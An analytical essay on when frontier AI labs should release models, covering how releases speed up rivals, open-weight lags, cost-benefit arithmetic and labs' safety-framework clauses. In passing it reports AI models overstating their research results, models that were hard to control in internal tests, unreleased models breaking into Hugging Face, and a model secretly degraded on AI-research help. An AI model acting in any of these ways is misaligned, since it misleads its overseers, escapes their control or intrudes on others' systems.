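| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
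| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 |

The gap between public and private test scores suggests that some open-weight developers train on public questions, or at least on very similar ones. If so, the lower figures are too low for unpublished tasks, and people may have to wait longer for an open-weight model that can really replace a closed one.

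Raschka's 93 days include 29 days after an open-weight model had already matched Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's level was unique to closed models for 64 days, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and then drops suddenly, so the lags on the day of release are a better guide to how long a new capability will stay unique. In Raschka's data these include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 175 for Ergo.

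An average can mislead about a particular skill. Six to seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April 2026 is early October to early November. AISI's tests in July don't support the claim, made in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), that such restrictions no longer mattered. The best open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, was about level with Opus 4.6 on short security tasks and with the still older Opus 4.5 on simulated attacks. AISI added that its estimate couldn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

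By late October, that had begun to look likely. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the next version, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A published fix shows where the flaw is, and Anthropic's test had similarly given its models known flaws. But Epoch AI used different flaws and conditions, so the result doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

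Once an open-weight model catches up, it may be far cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for each full attempt at its simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. For the price of one Opus attempt, a user could run V4-Pro about 71 times.

### Which unique capabilities speed up AI development

A capability can stay unique to one model for six months without speeding up AI research, as when the model's only unique skill is attacking browsers. A slight advantage in writing training code can help a rival lab more, even if it lasts only two months. If it raises the rival's research speed from 1.6 to 1.7 times the speed without AI, the rival gains about three and a half days over those two months.

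However, skills are rarely that separate. The review of Mythos Preview quotes Anthropic as saying that it hadn't trained the model specifically for security work, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Those improvements do help with AI research, so a striking result in security may indicate a less visible gain in something that rivals care about more.

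How much time a skill saves depends on how much of the work it affects. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four writing code, five waiting for experiments and one deciding what to try. A model that writes code twice as fast would cut the project to eight weeks. A model with good research judgement might choose experiments so well that the lab needs to run only half as many. That would halve both the coding and the waiting, so the project would take 5.5 weeks, saving more than twice as much time as the faster coding.

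Epoch AI tested whether models have that kind of judgement in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The models had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen. It trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and they were scored on the share of the human method's improvement that they achieved.

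OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent. Both also overstated their results in their reports, so a lab using them would have to spend time checking. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the published method and still didn't fully match it. Unseen tasks matter because, within months, models could partly rely on memory in a test meant to measure invention.

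On this evidence, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 gave rivals a new ability to invent training methods. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, but a rival would have learned far more from reading the human paper. The evidence is thin because Owen and Bye describe early results based on a single method. A lab could also give a model much more computing power or use a stronger internal model.

Models are much better at other parts of the work. Owen and Bye list software engineering, creating training data and improving a system against a fixed measure among the things AI can already do. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. These abilities save labs a great deal of time, but several companies sell models that have them, so each new release adds only a little. But the first public model to invent good training methods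 reliably would give every rival without such a model something it couldn't buy elsewhere until a competitor caught up.

The releasing lab can also block such uses. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model give worse help with building advanced AI, at first without telling users. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that developers objected strongly and that Anthropic soon changed the policy. Fable 5 now either refuses such requests or passes them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. When Opus 4.8 answers, a rival gets only the help it could already get from Anthropic's previous flagship. The original policy would also have spoiled any outside test of Fable 5's research ability, because testers would have measured the weakened model without knowing it.

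## Deciding whether, when and how to release

A lab that has estimated how many months a release would save its rivals still has to weigh those months against what the release would achieve, which means expressing both in the same unit. Money is a crude unit, but using it shows which assumptions matter most.

### A worked decision

Suppose lab A has a finished model and can release it now or in six months. The figures below are invented, and each is the effect of releasing now rather than waiting.

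| | Releasing now instead of in six months |
|---|---|
| Extra profit | +$250 million |
| Benefits to users beyond what they pay | +$200 million |
| Defensive uses, such as finding security flaws | +$150 million |
| Safety research by outsiders | +$50 million |
| Misuse | −$50 million |
| Total before any effect on rivals | +$600 million |

Lab A has one close rival. It thinks that releasing its model now rather than waiting would bring $600 million in benefits, but that each month the release saves the rival would do $200 million of harm. It should therefore release now if that would save the rival less than three months, and otherwise wait.

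How many months a release saves a rival depends on when the rival would have developed the capability on its own. Suppose the rival needs two months to absorb a release, and someone else will reveal the same thing in six months. If lab A releases now, the rival has the capability by month 2. If lab A waits, the rival has it by month 8 at the latest, or sooner if it gets there on its own.

| Rival's independent arrival date | Months gained | Harm | Net effect of releasing now | Better choice |
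|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4.5 | 2.5 | $500 million | +$100 million | Release |
| Month 5.5 | 3.5 | $700 million | −$100 million | Wait |

A one-month change in the rival's date reverses the choice, and labs can rarely date a rival's work that precisely. A small chance of a much later date can also reverse it. If lab A puts the chance of month 4.5 at 80 percent and the chance of month 8 or later at 20 percent, the rival's expected gain is at least 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.2 months, which means at least $640 million of expected harm. Lab A should then wait, even though releasing would be the better choice if the most likely date were certain.

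Lab A also has to decide whose gains to count. If half of its extra profit would come from customers who would otherwise have paid a competitor, that $125 million isn't a gain to society. Leaving it out lowers the total to $475 million, which makes waiting the better choice even if the rival would arrive at month 4.5.

Sometimes lab A can decide without estimating how much its release would speed up the rival. Waiting six months can delay the rival by at most six months, so if lab A estimates the harm at less than $100 million a month, it should release now, whatever the rival's date.

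### What a month is worth

The dollar value of a month's delay is the hardest figure to justify, because it depends on probabilities too small for anyone to measure. If a month's delay lowers the chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion by one in 100,000, it is worth $200 million. Someone who thinks the reduction is one in 10,000 would value the month at $2 billion, and lab A could then accept only nine days of acceleration instead of three months.

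People don't even agree that acceleration is harmful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February, has a section called "Acceleration dynamics" that gives arguments on both sides. Faster progress may raise the risk because:

- researchers have less time to study systems that are capable enough to teach them something but not yet dangerous
- labs have fewer chances to improve their safeguards before AI becomes very powerful
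- everyone else has less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it.

On the other side, Anthropic says faster progress may preserve the lead that democracies have over authoritarian states. It may also mean that advanced AI is built with something like today's training methods, which Anthropic thinks are less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. Finally, advanced AI would arrive while chips are still fairly scarce, which leaves less room for a sudden jump. This last argument resembles Christiano's argument about overhang.

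The argument about democracies doesn't support speeding up every rival. A release that mainly helps Chinese labs would shrink the lead that Anthropic wants to preserve. A lab should therefore assign a separate value to a one-month gain for each rival, and perhaps for each way of helping it. Anthropic thinks models that rivals build by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a month gained that way may do more harm than a month gained from a published safety method.

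Anthropic also says that being a frontier company lets it put extra effort into beneficial uses such as medicine and education, develop safety practices that competitors can afford to copy, and inform governments and the public about AI. Its examples include discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits, published methods for preventing misuse, and advice on export controls and California's AI legislation.

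These are benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier, which differ from the benefits of releasing a particular model on a particular date. Anthropic could probably release one model three months later and still stay at the frontier, so its argument supports the company's existence more strongly than it supports any one release.

Anthropic concluded in February that its development and deployment so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", while calling acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". It did not estimate how many months it had saved other developers or how much harm each month would do, so readers can't tell how much acceleration would change its conclusion.

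Anthropic reached the same conclusion in August, after raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It had said in February that it might have to rely more on the case for its benefits if the risks rose. According to thezvi, the August list of benefits includes the delayed release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's refusal to support certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its backing for some safety laws.

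thezvi sees some merit in these claims but thinks Anthropic can't be objective about whether its own work should continue. The blogger also adds a cost that was missing from the company's list of ways it speeds up others, which is that competitors push harder when they are behind. OpenAI's code reds support this, although they also show that much of the extra effort comes from other projects.

Part of Anthropic's case has always been that rapid progress is coming anyway. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it might prefer slower progress but had to prepare for the outcomes it expected. That is a reasonable way to plan safety research. It is less useful for deciding on a release, because the lab then has to estimate, rather than assume, how much of the progress would have come anyway.

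### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei continued internal safety testing instead, partly to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and a race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," but that it was "not totally clear-cut."

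Amodei discussed the decision again on a podcast in February 2026. NDTV quotes him as saying that an early release might have started an arms race and left too little time to build such systems safely. He called Anthropic's position a "one-time overhang" because only a few companies could then see how powerful the models were. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he also called the decision "very commercially expensive".

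When a lab releases a model, nobody can usually observe when the next revealing release would have come without it. In this case, Anthropic held Claude back in the summer, and ChatGPT came out about three months later. Releasing Claude in the summer could therefore have brought rivals' reactions forward by about three months at most, unless it had changed something that ChatGPT did not. ChatGPT preceded GPT-4 by a similar gap of 15 weeks, so Christiano's estimate that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks is a rough guide to how much Anthropic delayed AGI by waiting.

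The true figure could be lower. Some outsiders have speculated that people at OpenAI had seen or heard about Claude, and that this encouraged them to build ChatGPT, though nobody has published good evidence. If they are right, Anthropic gave up the revenue but still put pressure on its rival. Holding back a release avoids that pressure only if staff, testers and visitors also keep quiet about the model.

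### When a rival has already released

Once one lab has shown that a capability is possible, other labs may learn nothing new from a second lab's similar release.

Suppose lab A releases a model at month 0, and lab C needs six months to learn enough from it to catch up. Lab B has a similar model ready at month 1. If B offers its model through an API and C would need six months to learn from that too, C still catches up at month 6, so B's release doesn't speed it up. If B instead publishes the weights and C needs only a month to use them, C catches up at month 2, four months sooner. A's earlier release is therefore a good reason for B to consider a similar release acceptable, but it doesn't justify a more open one.

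The benefits of lab B's release also shrink, because people who can already use lab A's model, including defenders and safety researchers, gain only what lab B's model does better or more cheaply. Lab B's profits may shrink much less, because it can win customers from lab A. Lab B can therefore have a strong commercial reason to release a model that adds little for anyone else.

Once the first lab has released its model, the second lab loses more by waiting, because customers are getting used to a competitor's product. It will therefore be tempted to cut its testing short. Before deciding, it should write down which tests it would drop and what each might have found.

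Small advances can also add up. Suppose B responds to A's release with a model one month ahead of it, and A then responds with a model one month ahead of B's. Each lab can say that its release barely moved the frontier, but after six steps, publicly available models are half a year ahead of where they started. A lab responding to a rival's release can avoid this by releasing only models that match those already available.

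*Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the company's statement, repeats Anthropic's explanation that it released Claude in 2023 because Claude was no longer so far ahead of the best public models. One participant noted that Claude still seemed to be slightly ahead. The same person had heard from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, where it might speed up the race.

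### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version was slightly ahead of the best public models. Some people who had spoken with the company's leaders believed it had promised to release only second-best models. Others, including some staff, denied that it had ever promised this. Rivals would have learned little from a second-best model, so critics had reason to care whether Anthropic had changed its policy.

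Critics said that Claude 3 was bad for "race dynamics", which could mean several things. One defender of the release tried to separate them by supposing that OpenAI would respond by launching its next model three months earlier. Those months had to come from somewhere:

1. pre-training
2. post-training
3. safety testing
4. product development and trials with users.

OpenAI needed a model better than Claude 3, so any time it saved would have to come from safety testing or product development. The defender didn't expect the next model to be catastrophic even with less testing, but worried that OpenAI would get used to testing less before it released later, more dangerous models. However, an embarrassing launch might make the company test more.

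A lab can launch a model three months early without its research being three months ahead. If OpenAI saves the time by cutting tests, its researchers get the model no sooner, and the harm comes from releasing it with less checking. If it saves the time by moving chips from other projects, the model itself arrives earlier. A lab deciding whether to release will misjudge at least one of these cases if it assumes that each month saved does the same harm in both.

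The list leaves out some possibilities, such as OpenAI starting a training run sooner or finishing it faster with more chips. The defender also accepted that OpenAI might put future staff and chips into capabilities instead of alignment if its lead shrank, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

The defender of the Claude 3 release thought that what rivals learned from it might speed up progress by three months at worst, but that OpenAI probably already knew everything it revealed. Google had published test results for Gemini Ultra before Claude 3 appeared, so only capabilities that Claude 3 had and Gemini lacked could have sped rivals up. The defender concluded that the release had probably not done net harm, partly because Anthropic's success had encouraged OpenAI to do more on safety. Critics replied that if Anthropic's safety work was inadequate, imitating it could give other labs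 false confidence.

### Options between release and silence

Labs usually have options between a full release and complete secrecy. Each one withholds some things from rivals and reveals others.

| Option | What it keeps from rivals | What still reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Delay without an announcement | Everything, until the launch | Leaks |
| A quiet launch | Some of the publicity that attracts money and alarms managers | The model and proof that it works |
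| Hidden reasoning | The most useful text for distillation | Answers, and help with research |
| Blocking certain requests | Help with whatever the lab blocks | Everything else the model can do |
| Restricted access | Outputs and help with research, except for approved users | Proof that it works, and the publicity |
| Defenders first | The same, for a limited time | The same, and later the model |

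The forecasters OpenAI consulted before GPT-4 expected both a delay and a quieter launch to reduce acceleration. But a delay works only until somebody else releases something similar. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with weaker versions, because it feared misuse. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, then at Nvidia, who thought the staged release was of little use because the work was "very easily replicable". Huyen saw more value in the precedent it might set.

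A delay also gives competitors time to get ahead. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work and slowed the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes between one company putting safety before speed and the whole field setting up ways to prevent a race to the bottom. OpenAI's pause was the first kind, which sets a company back more when its rivals keep going.

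Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but it also makes it harder for customers and outside researchers to check what the model was trying to do, or to notice when it reached a correct answer for a bad reason. This is a real drawback for a lab that wants to prevent distillation and support safety research.

Labs usually restrict the abilities that criminals could misuse, which may not be the ones that rivals want. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra broadly in September, it planned to limit only the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This restriction could do a lot to prevent attacks, but a rival lab would probably care more about the model's coding and reasoning.

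Restricted access can also fail. thezvi reports that a few contractors exploited a weakness to get a key to Mythos Preview, which let them use the model without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi was mainly concerned that somebody could have used the key for distillation.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said that, because of hacking risks, it would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing such dangers, told Axios that the model had the skills of an advanced security researcher and was "extremely autonomous" (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

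On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers. Anthropic routes certain Fable 5 requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected some harmless requests to be rerouted as well. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, which made its outputs more expensive to collect.

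In the 63 days between the two launches, the restriction kept most rivals from using the model or training on its outputs. They could still learn what such a model could do, because Anthropic published the test results. OpenAI had little to learn from those results. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model.

GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the announcement, so Anthropic's restriction could delay a third lab by at most 16 days for any capability that GPT-5.5 shared with Mythos Preview. The delay could be as long as 63 days only for abilities unique to Mythos Preview, such as building certain attacks on browsers, and most of those would have been of little use in training another model. The restriction probably did little to slow rivals, and it is easier to justify by the time it gave defenders.

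### The Oracle's Gambit

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt and colleagues use a mathematical game to study how much time defenders should get with a new model before attackers can use it. The players are a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by choosing how long only the defender may use the model. It can choose zero, which is an ordinary public release, or keep the model from both sides for the whole 48-week game. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and the others respond.

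The defender and attacker then each take one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, and users then take nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from a fix the defender has already shipped. Better AI makes each action more likely to succeed.

Equal access favours the attacker because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. If an action has a chance *p* of succeeding each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues use 31 percent for finding a flaw and 26 percent for building an attack, so the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The same calculation gives these averages for a single flaw:

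| Who has which model | Attack ready after | Fix shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up both but widens the attacker's lead from about 1.5 weeks to about three. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead. The gap between the two sides therefore matters more than the level of capability they share. In the full game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changes the defender's losses.

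For Mythos Preview, the best choice in the game is to give defenders 24 weeks alone with the model, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The exact length isn't reliable, because it falls to 12 weeks if there is one flaw instead of two and depends on an assumed penalty for delay. Five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from published test results. The preference for some head start is more robust and held in 80 to 95 percent of random variations for each new model.

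The game leaves out competition between labs, which Landolt and colleagues suggest as future work. In reality, attackers could use GPT-5.5 after little more than two weeks, whatever Anthropic did. If GPT-5.5 had been as good at building attacks as Anthropic's model, waiting out the other 22 weeks of the ideal window would have cost Anthropic revenue and kept benefits from users without preserving the defenders' advantage. GPT-5.5 was much worse at attacking browsers, so some of the advantage probably lasted longer.

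The game also leaves out what rivals learn from a release. If it included this, the lab might prefer a longer window, because the window keeps the model's outputs from rivals. But some companies with a lot of software to defend are also rival labs. Google, for example, makes both the Chrome browser and the Gemini models. A lab that gives such companies early access for security work may be helping its strongest competitors first.

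### Keeping a model internal

Anthropic went further with Model 2, which it has no plans to release. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. thezvi suggests that Anthropic may also be withholding the model because it is too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors. Anthropic hasn't said that it is withholding Model 2 to avoid speeding up rivals, so the case is weak evidence that labs make decisions for that reason.

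A developer that keeps a model internal prevents rivals from using it but can still use it to speed up its own research. Suppose Model 2 raises Anthropic's research speed from 1.7 to 1.8 times the speed without AI, and the company would otherwise have waited six months for an equally good tool. Anthropic would gain 6 × (1 − 1.7/1.8) months, or about ten days. If a competitor then hurries to keep up, some of that acceleration still spreads to other labs.

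Mills reported that by November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models were safe to release, and that the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and use them only inside the companies. One proposal was to keep the frontier models in-house and offer customers products for work such as science and mathematics.

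An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it was responsible for its models from training onward, including when it used them itself, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

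Anthropic's reply is right that an unreleased model can still do harm outside the company. Unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July. Someone could also steal an unreleased model. thezvi notes that Anthropic's security measures for its model weights aren't meant to stop nation-states, and thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad. A government that stole the weights could give its own labs far more than they would have got from an API.

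If labs stop releasing their best models, the public will also know less about what AI can do. Christiano's argument about overhang then applies to governments and voters, who may prepare too little and be surprised later. A lab can reduce that problem by publishing test results without releasing the model, though rivals will read them too.

Some insiders think the labs should stop training new models entirely. The labs would give up far more than they would by holding back a release, but they also couldn't use an unreleased model to build the next one.

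## Company rules that respond to a rival's release

Several labs have written rules for what they may do if a rival releases a dangerous model first. These rules appear in their safety frameworks, public documents in which labs explain how they test for and guard against severe risks. In an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such a framework by October 2025. At least six of these organisations compared their own models with competitors' models in some way.

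Suppose lab B has released a model that can help with a cyberattack, and lab A has an equally capable model with stronger safeguards. If A loosens its safeguards, a criminal who can already use B's model seems to gain nothing. A's safeguards also cost money. For instance, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing load, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Lab A may therefore conclude that it is paying for extra safeguards that protect nobody.

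The same reasoning can apply to acceleration, since rival labs that have already learned from B's model that something is possible will learn little from A's. But marginal risk depends on what users can do with the models available to them, while acceleration depends on what rival labs know and lack. A model with no new dangerous skill adds little marginal risk, yet its release could save a rival months if the developer also publishes a cheaper training method. The written rules cover marginal risk but mostly omit acceleration.

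### What the rules allow

The rules differ in what they compare and what the lab may do as a result. This section describes Google DeepMind's and Meta's rules as they stood in October 2025.

| Lab | Date of wording | Comparison | What the lab may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Risks from other developers' models | Go ahead despite high industry-wide risk, after extra analysis and approval |
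| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards for that kind of danger |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Similar public models with weaker security | Protect its own model less strictly |
| Meta | February 2025 | The world without this particular model | Treat the model as below its "critical" threshold |

OpenAI's clause requires the company to rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its safeguards, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause still drew criticism when OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025).

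The last condition stops two labs that both follow it from undercutting each other, but both could still weaken their safeguards to just above the level of a third lab that follows no such rule. If labs A and B's safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests and lab C's block 60 percent, A and B could each drop to 61 percent and still be more protective than C. Only OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent that, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

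OpenAI may yet change the clause, because by August 2026 it was rewriting the framework that contains it. In May, OpenAI (2026) had described that framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. On 1 September, it still used the existing version to classify Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Once OpenAI releases a model at that level, other labs with similar rules can use it as their baseline, just as OpenAI can use a rival's release as its own.

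Google DeepMind's clause concerns how well the company protects a model's weights from theft. If similar models with weaker security are already public, thieves have less reason to steal Google DeepMind's model. That is a sensible argument about misuse, but a rival lab might still want the weights to see how the company built the model.

Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that model. If a terrorist could carry out an attack with either of two models, neither uniquely enables it. This is another case of overdetermination, and it could leave two dangerous models below the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

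### When Anthropic must wait

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the current version on 2 December, defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk once one considers the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, its risk report must also cover:

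- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report too.

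Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its competitors. The two that involve delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that pass its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
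| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

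Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to make its model safe. After six months a competitor catches up, and Anthropic's promise to delay lapses with three months of safety work unfinished. But the time limit makes some sense if the delay is meant to slow rivals, because Anthropic can't keep the capability secret by waiting once a competitor has released a similar model.

If even one careless competitor were close behind, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because Anthropic wouldn't have a significant lead and its competitors wouldn't all be careful. That is also when people would most want somebody to slow down. Anthropic says the policy doesn't prevent it from pausing in other cases and that it would strongly consider doing so, but the decision would be its own.

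Uncertainty about rivals also favours going ahead, because Anthropic promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and labs can rarely see one another's internal models. But if a lab estimates how much a release would speed up a rival, the same uncertainty can favour waiting, because a small chance that the rival is far behind can account for most of the expected speed-up.

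Outsiders can't easily tell whether these promises already apply. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. The promise that applies if Anthropic is in the lead also covers models it will develop "imminently", but in the filing Anthropic doesn't name the future models or say when it expects them.

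On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying a new frontier model by six weeks and limiting staff use of it. Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said the delay could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January.

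Amodei's reason was that the safeguards were weak, which doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is ahead. A competitor's launch of a similar model before January wouldn't improve Anthropic's classifiers, but it would let Anthropic argue that its own release adds less risk. Anthropic's response would show more about how it uses marginal risk than the policy does.

### Anthropic's case for not promising to act alone

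Anthropic promised more in its first policy, in 2023, than it does now. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Under that policy, it could loosen its restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

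In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it expects to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's best course depends on what the others do:

1. The danger to society depends on all developers together.
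2. If a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful ones set the pace.
3. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.
4. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and colleagues had criticised this kind of reasoning four months before the rewrite. If labs set their safeguards by comparison with competitors, the least responsible lab can set the standard for everyone. They compare this to a company in the airline industry asking a regulator to let it cut its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. They also point out that strict safeguards can make up for their expense by attracting customers and staff and giving a company more influence over later regulation.

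Anthropic's argument also leaves out how much a careful lab speeds up the others by continuing. Suppose lab A continues and reaches a dangerous capability in month 10, and a careless rival reaches it in month 12. If A pauses instead, the rival has nobody to learn from and takes until month 15. The pause puts the careless lab first, but it also delays the capability by five months. Which outcome is safer depends on what people would do with those months and how much difference A's care makes. If the rival would get there in month 12 either way, the pause gains only two months and Anthropic's argument is much stronger.

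Amodei accepts part of this objection, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading lab can also raise safety standards. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices persuaded them to join, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Good practices could plausibly spread this way, but the evidence is one chief executive's recollection. This approach also works better for practices that outsiders can recognise, such as a delayed launch, than for a lab's private judgement that its release adds little.

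### What a lab needs to know about its rival

Before a lab lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, it has to establish three things. Williams and colleagues explain why each is hard to establish.

| What the lab must establish | Why it is difficult |
|---|---|
| The rival's model has passed the danger threshold | Labs struggle to judge even their own models, and public claims may exaggerate |
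| The rival's safeguards are weaker | Labs keep some safeguards secret, and different methods can work equally well |
| Lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise total risk | The answer depends on how many people use each model and how they use it |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. If a lab can't determine this for its own model with full access, it is unlikely to do so reliably for a competitor's model through an API.

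The errors can also compound. If a lab is 80 percent sure of each of the three points, and its errors are independent, it has about a 51 percent chance of being right about all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Commercial pressure makes this worse because any mistake that overstates the rival's danger or understates its safeguards gives the lab a reason to spend less.

Even if the lab is right about the rival's capabilities and safeguards, total risk can rise because more people use a poorly protected model. Suppose lab B has 10 million users and its model seriously harms one in a million of them each year, by giving bad medical advice, for example. Lab A has 40 million users and its model harms one in ten million. Together they harm 14 people a year. If A lowers its safeguards to B's level, the total rises to 50. Even if A stays twice as safe as B, the total rises to 30, more than double the original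 harm, although the worst model on the market is no worse than before.

Misuse doesn't necessarily grow with the number of ordinary users, but the argument still holds only if criminals know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it, which may not be true of many of them. An amateur who already has an account with the better-known lab may never have heard of an obscure open-weight model, or may be unable to run it. Criminals could also combine two models with different strengths to do something neither could do alone.

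The reasoning is weakest for models that act on their own. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a second, independent one has the same chance, the combined chance is about 2 percent, because the first model's danger doesn't reduce the second's. The combined chance could be higher if the models can exchange code or plans.

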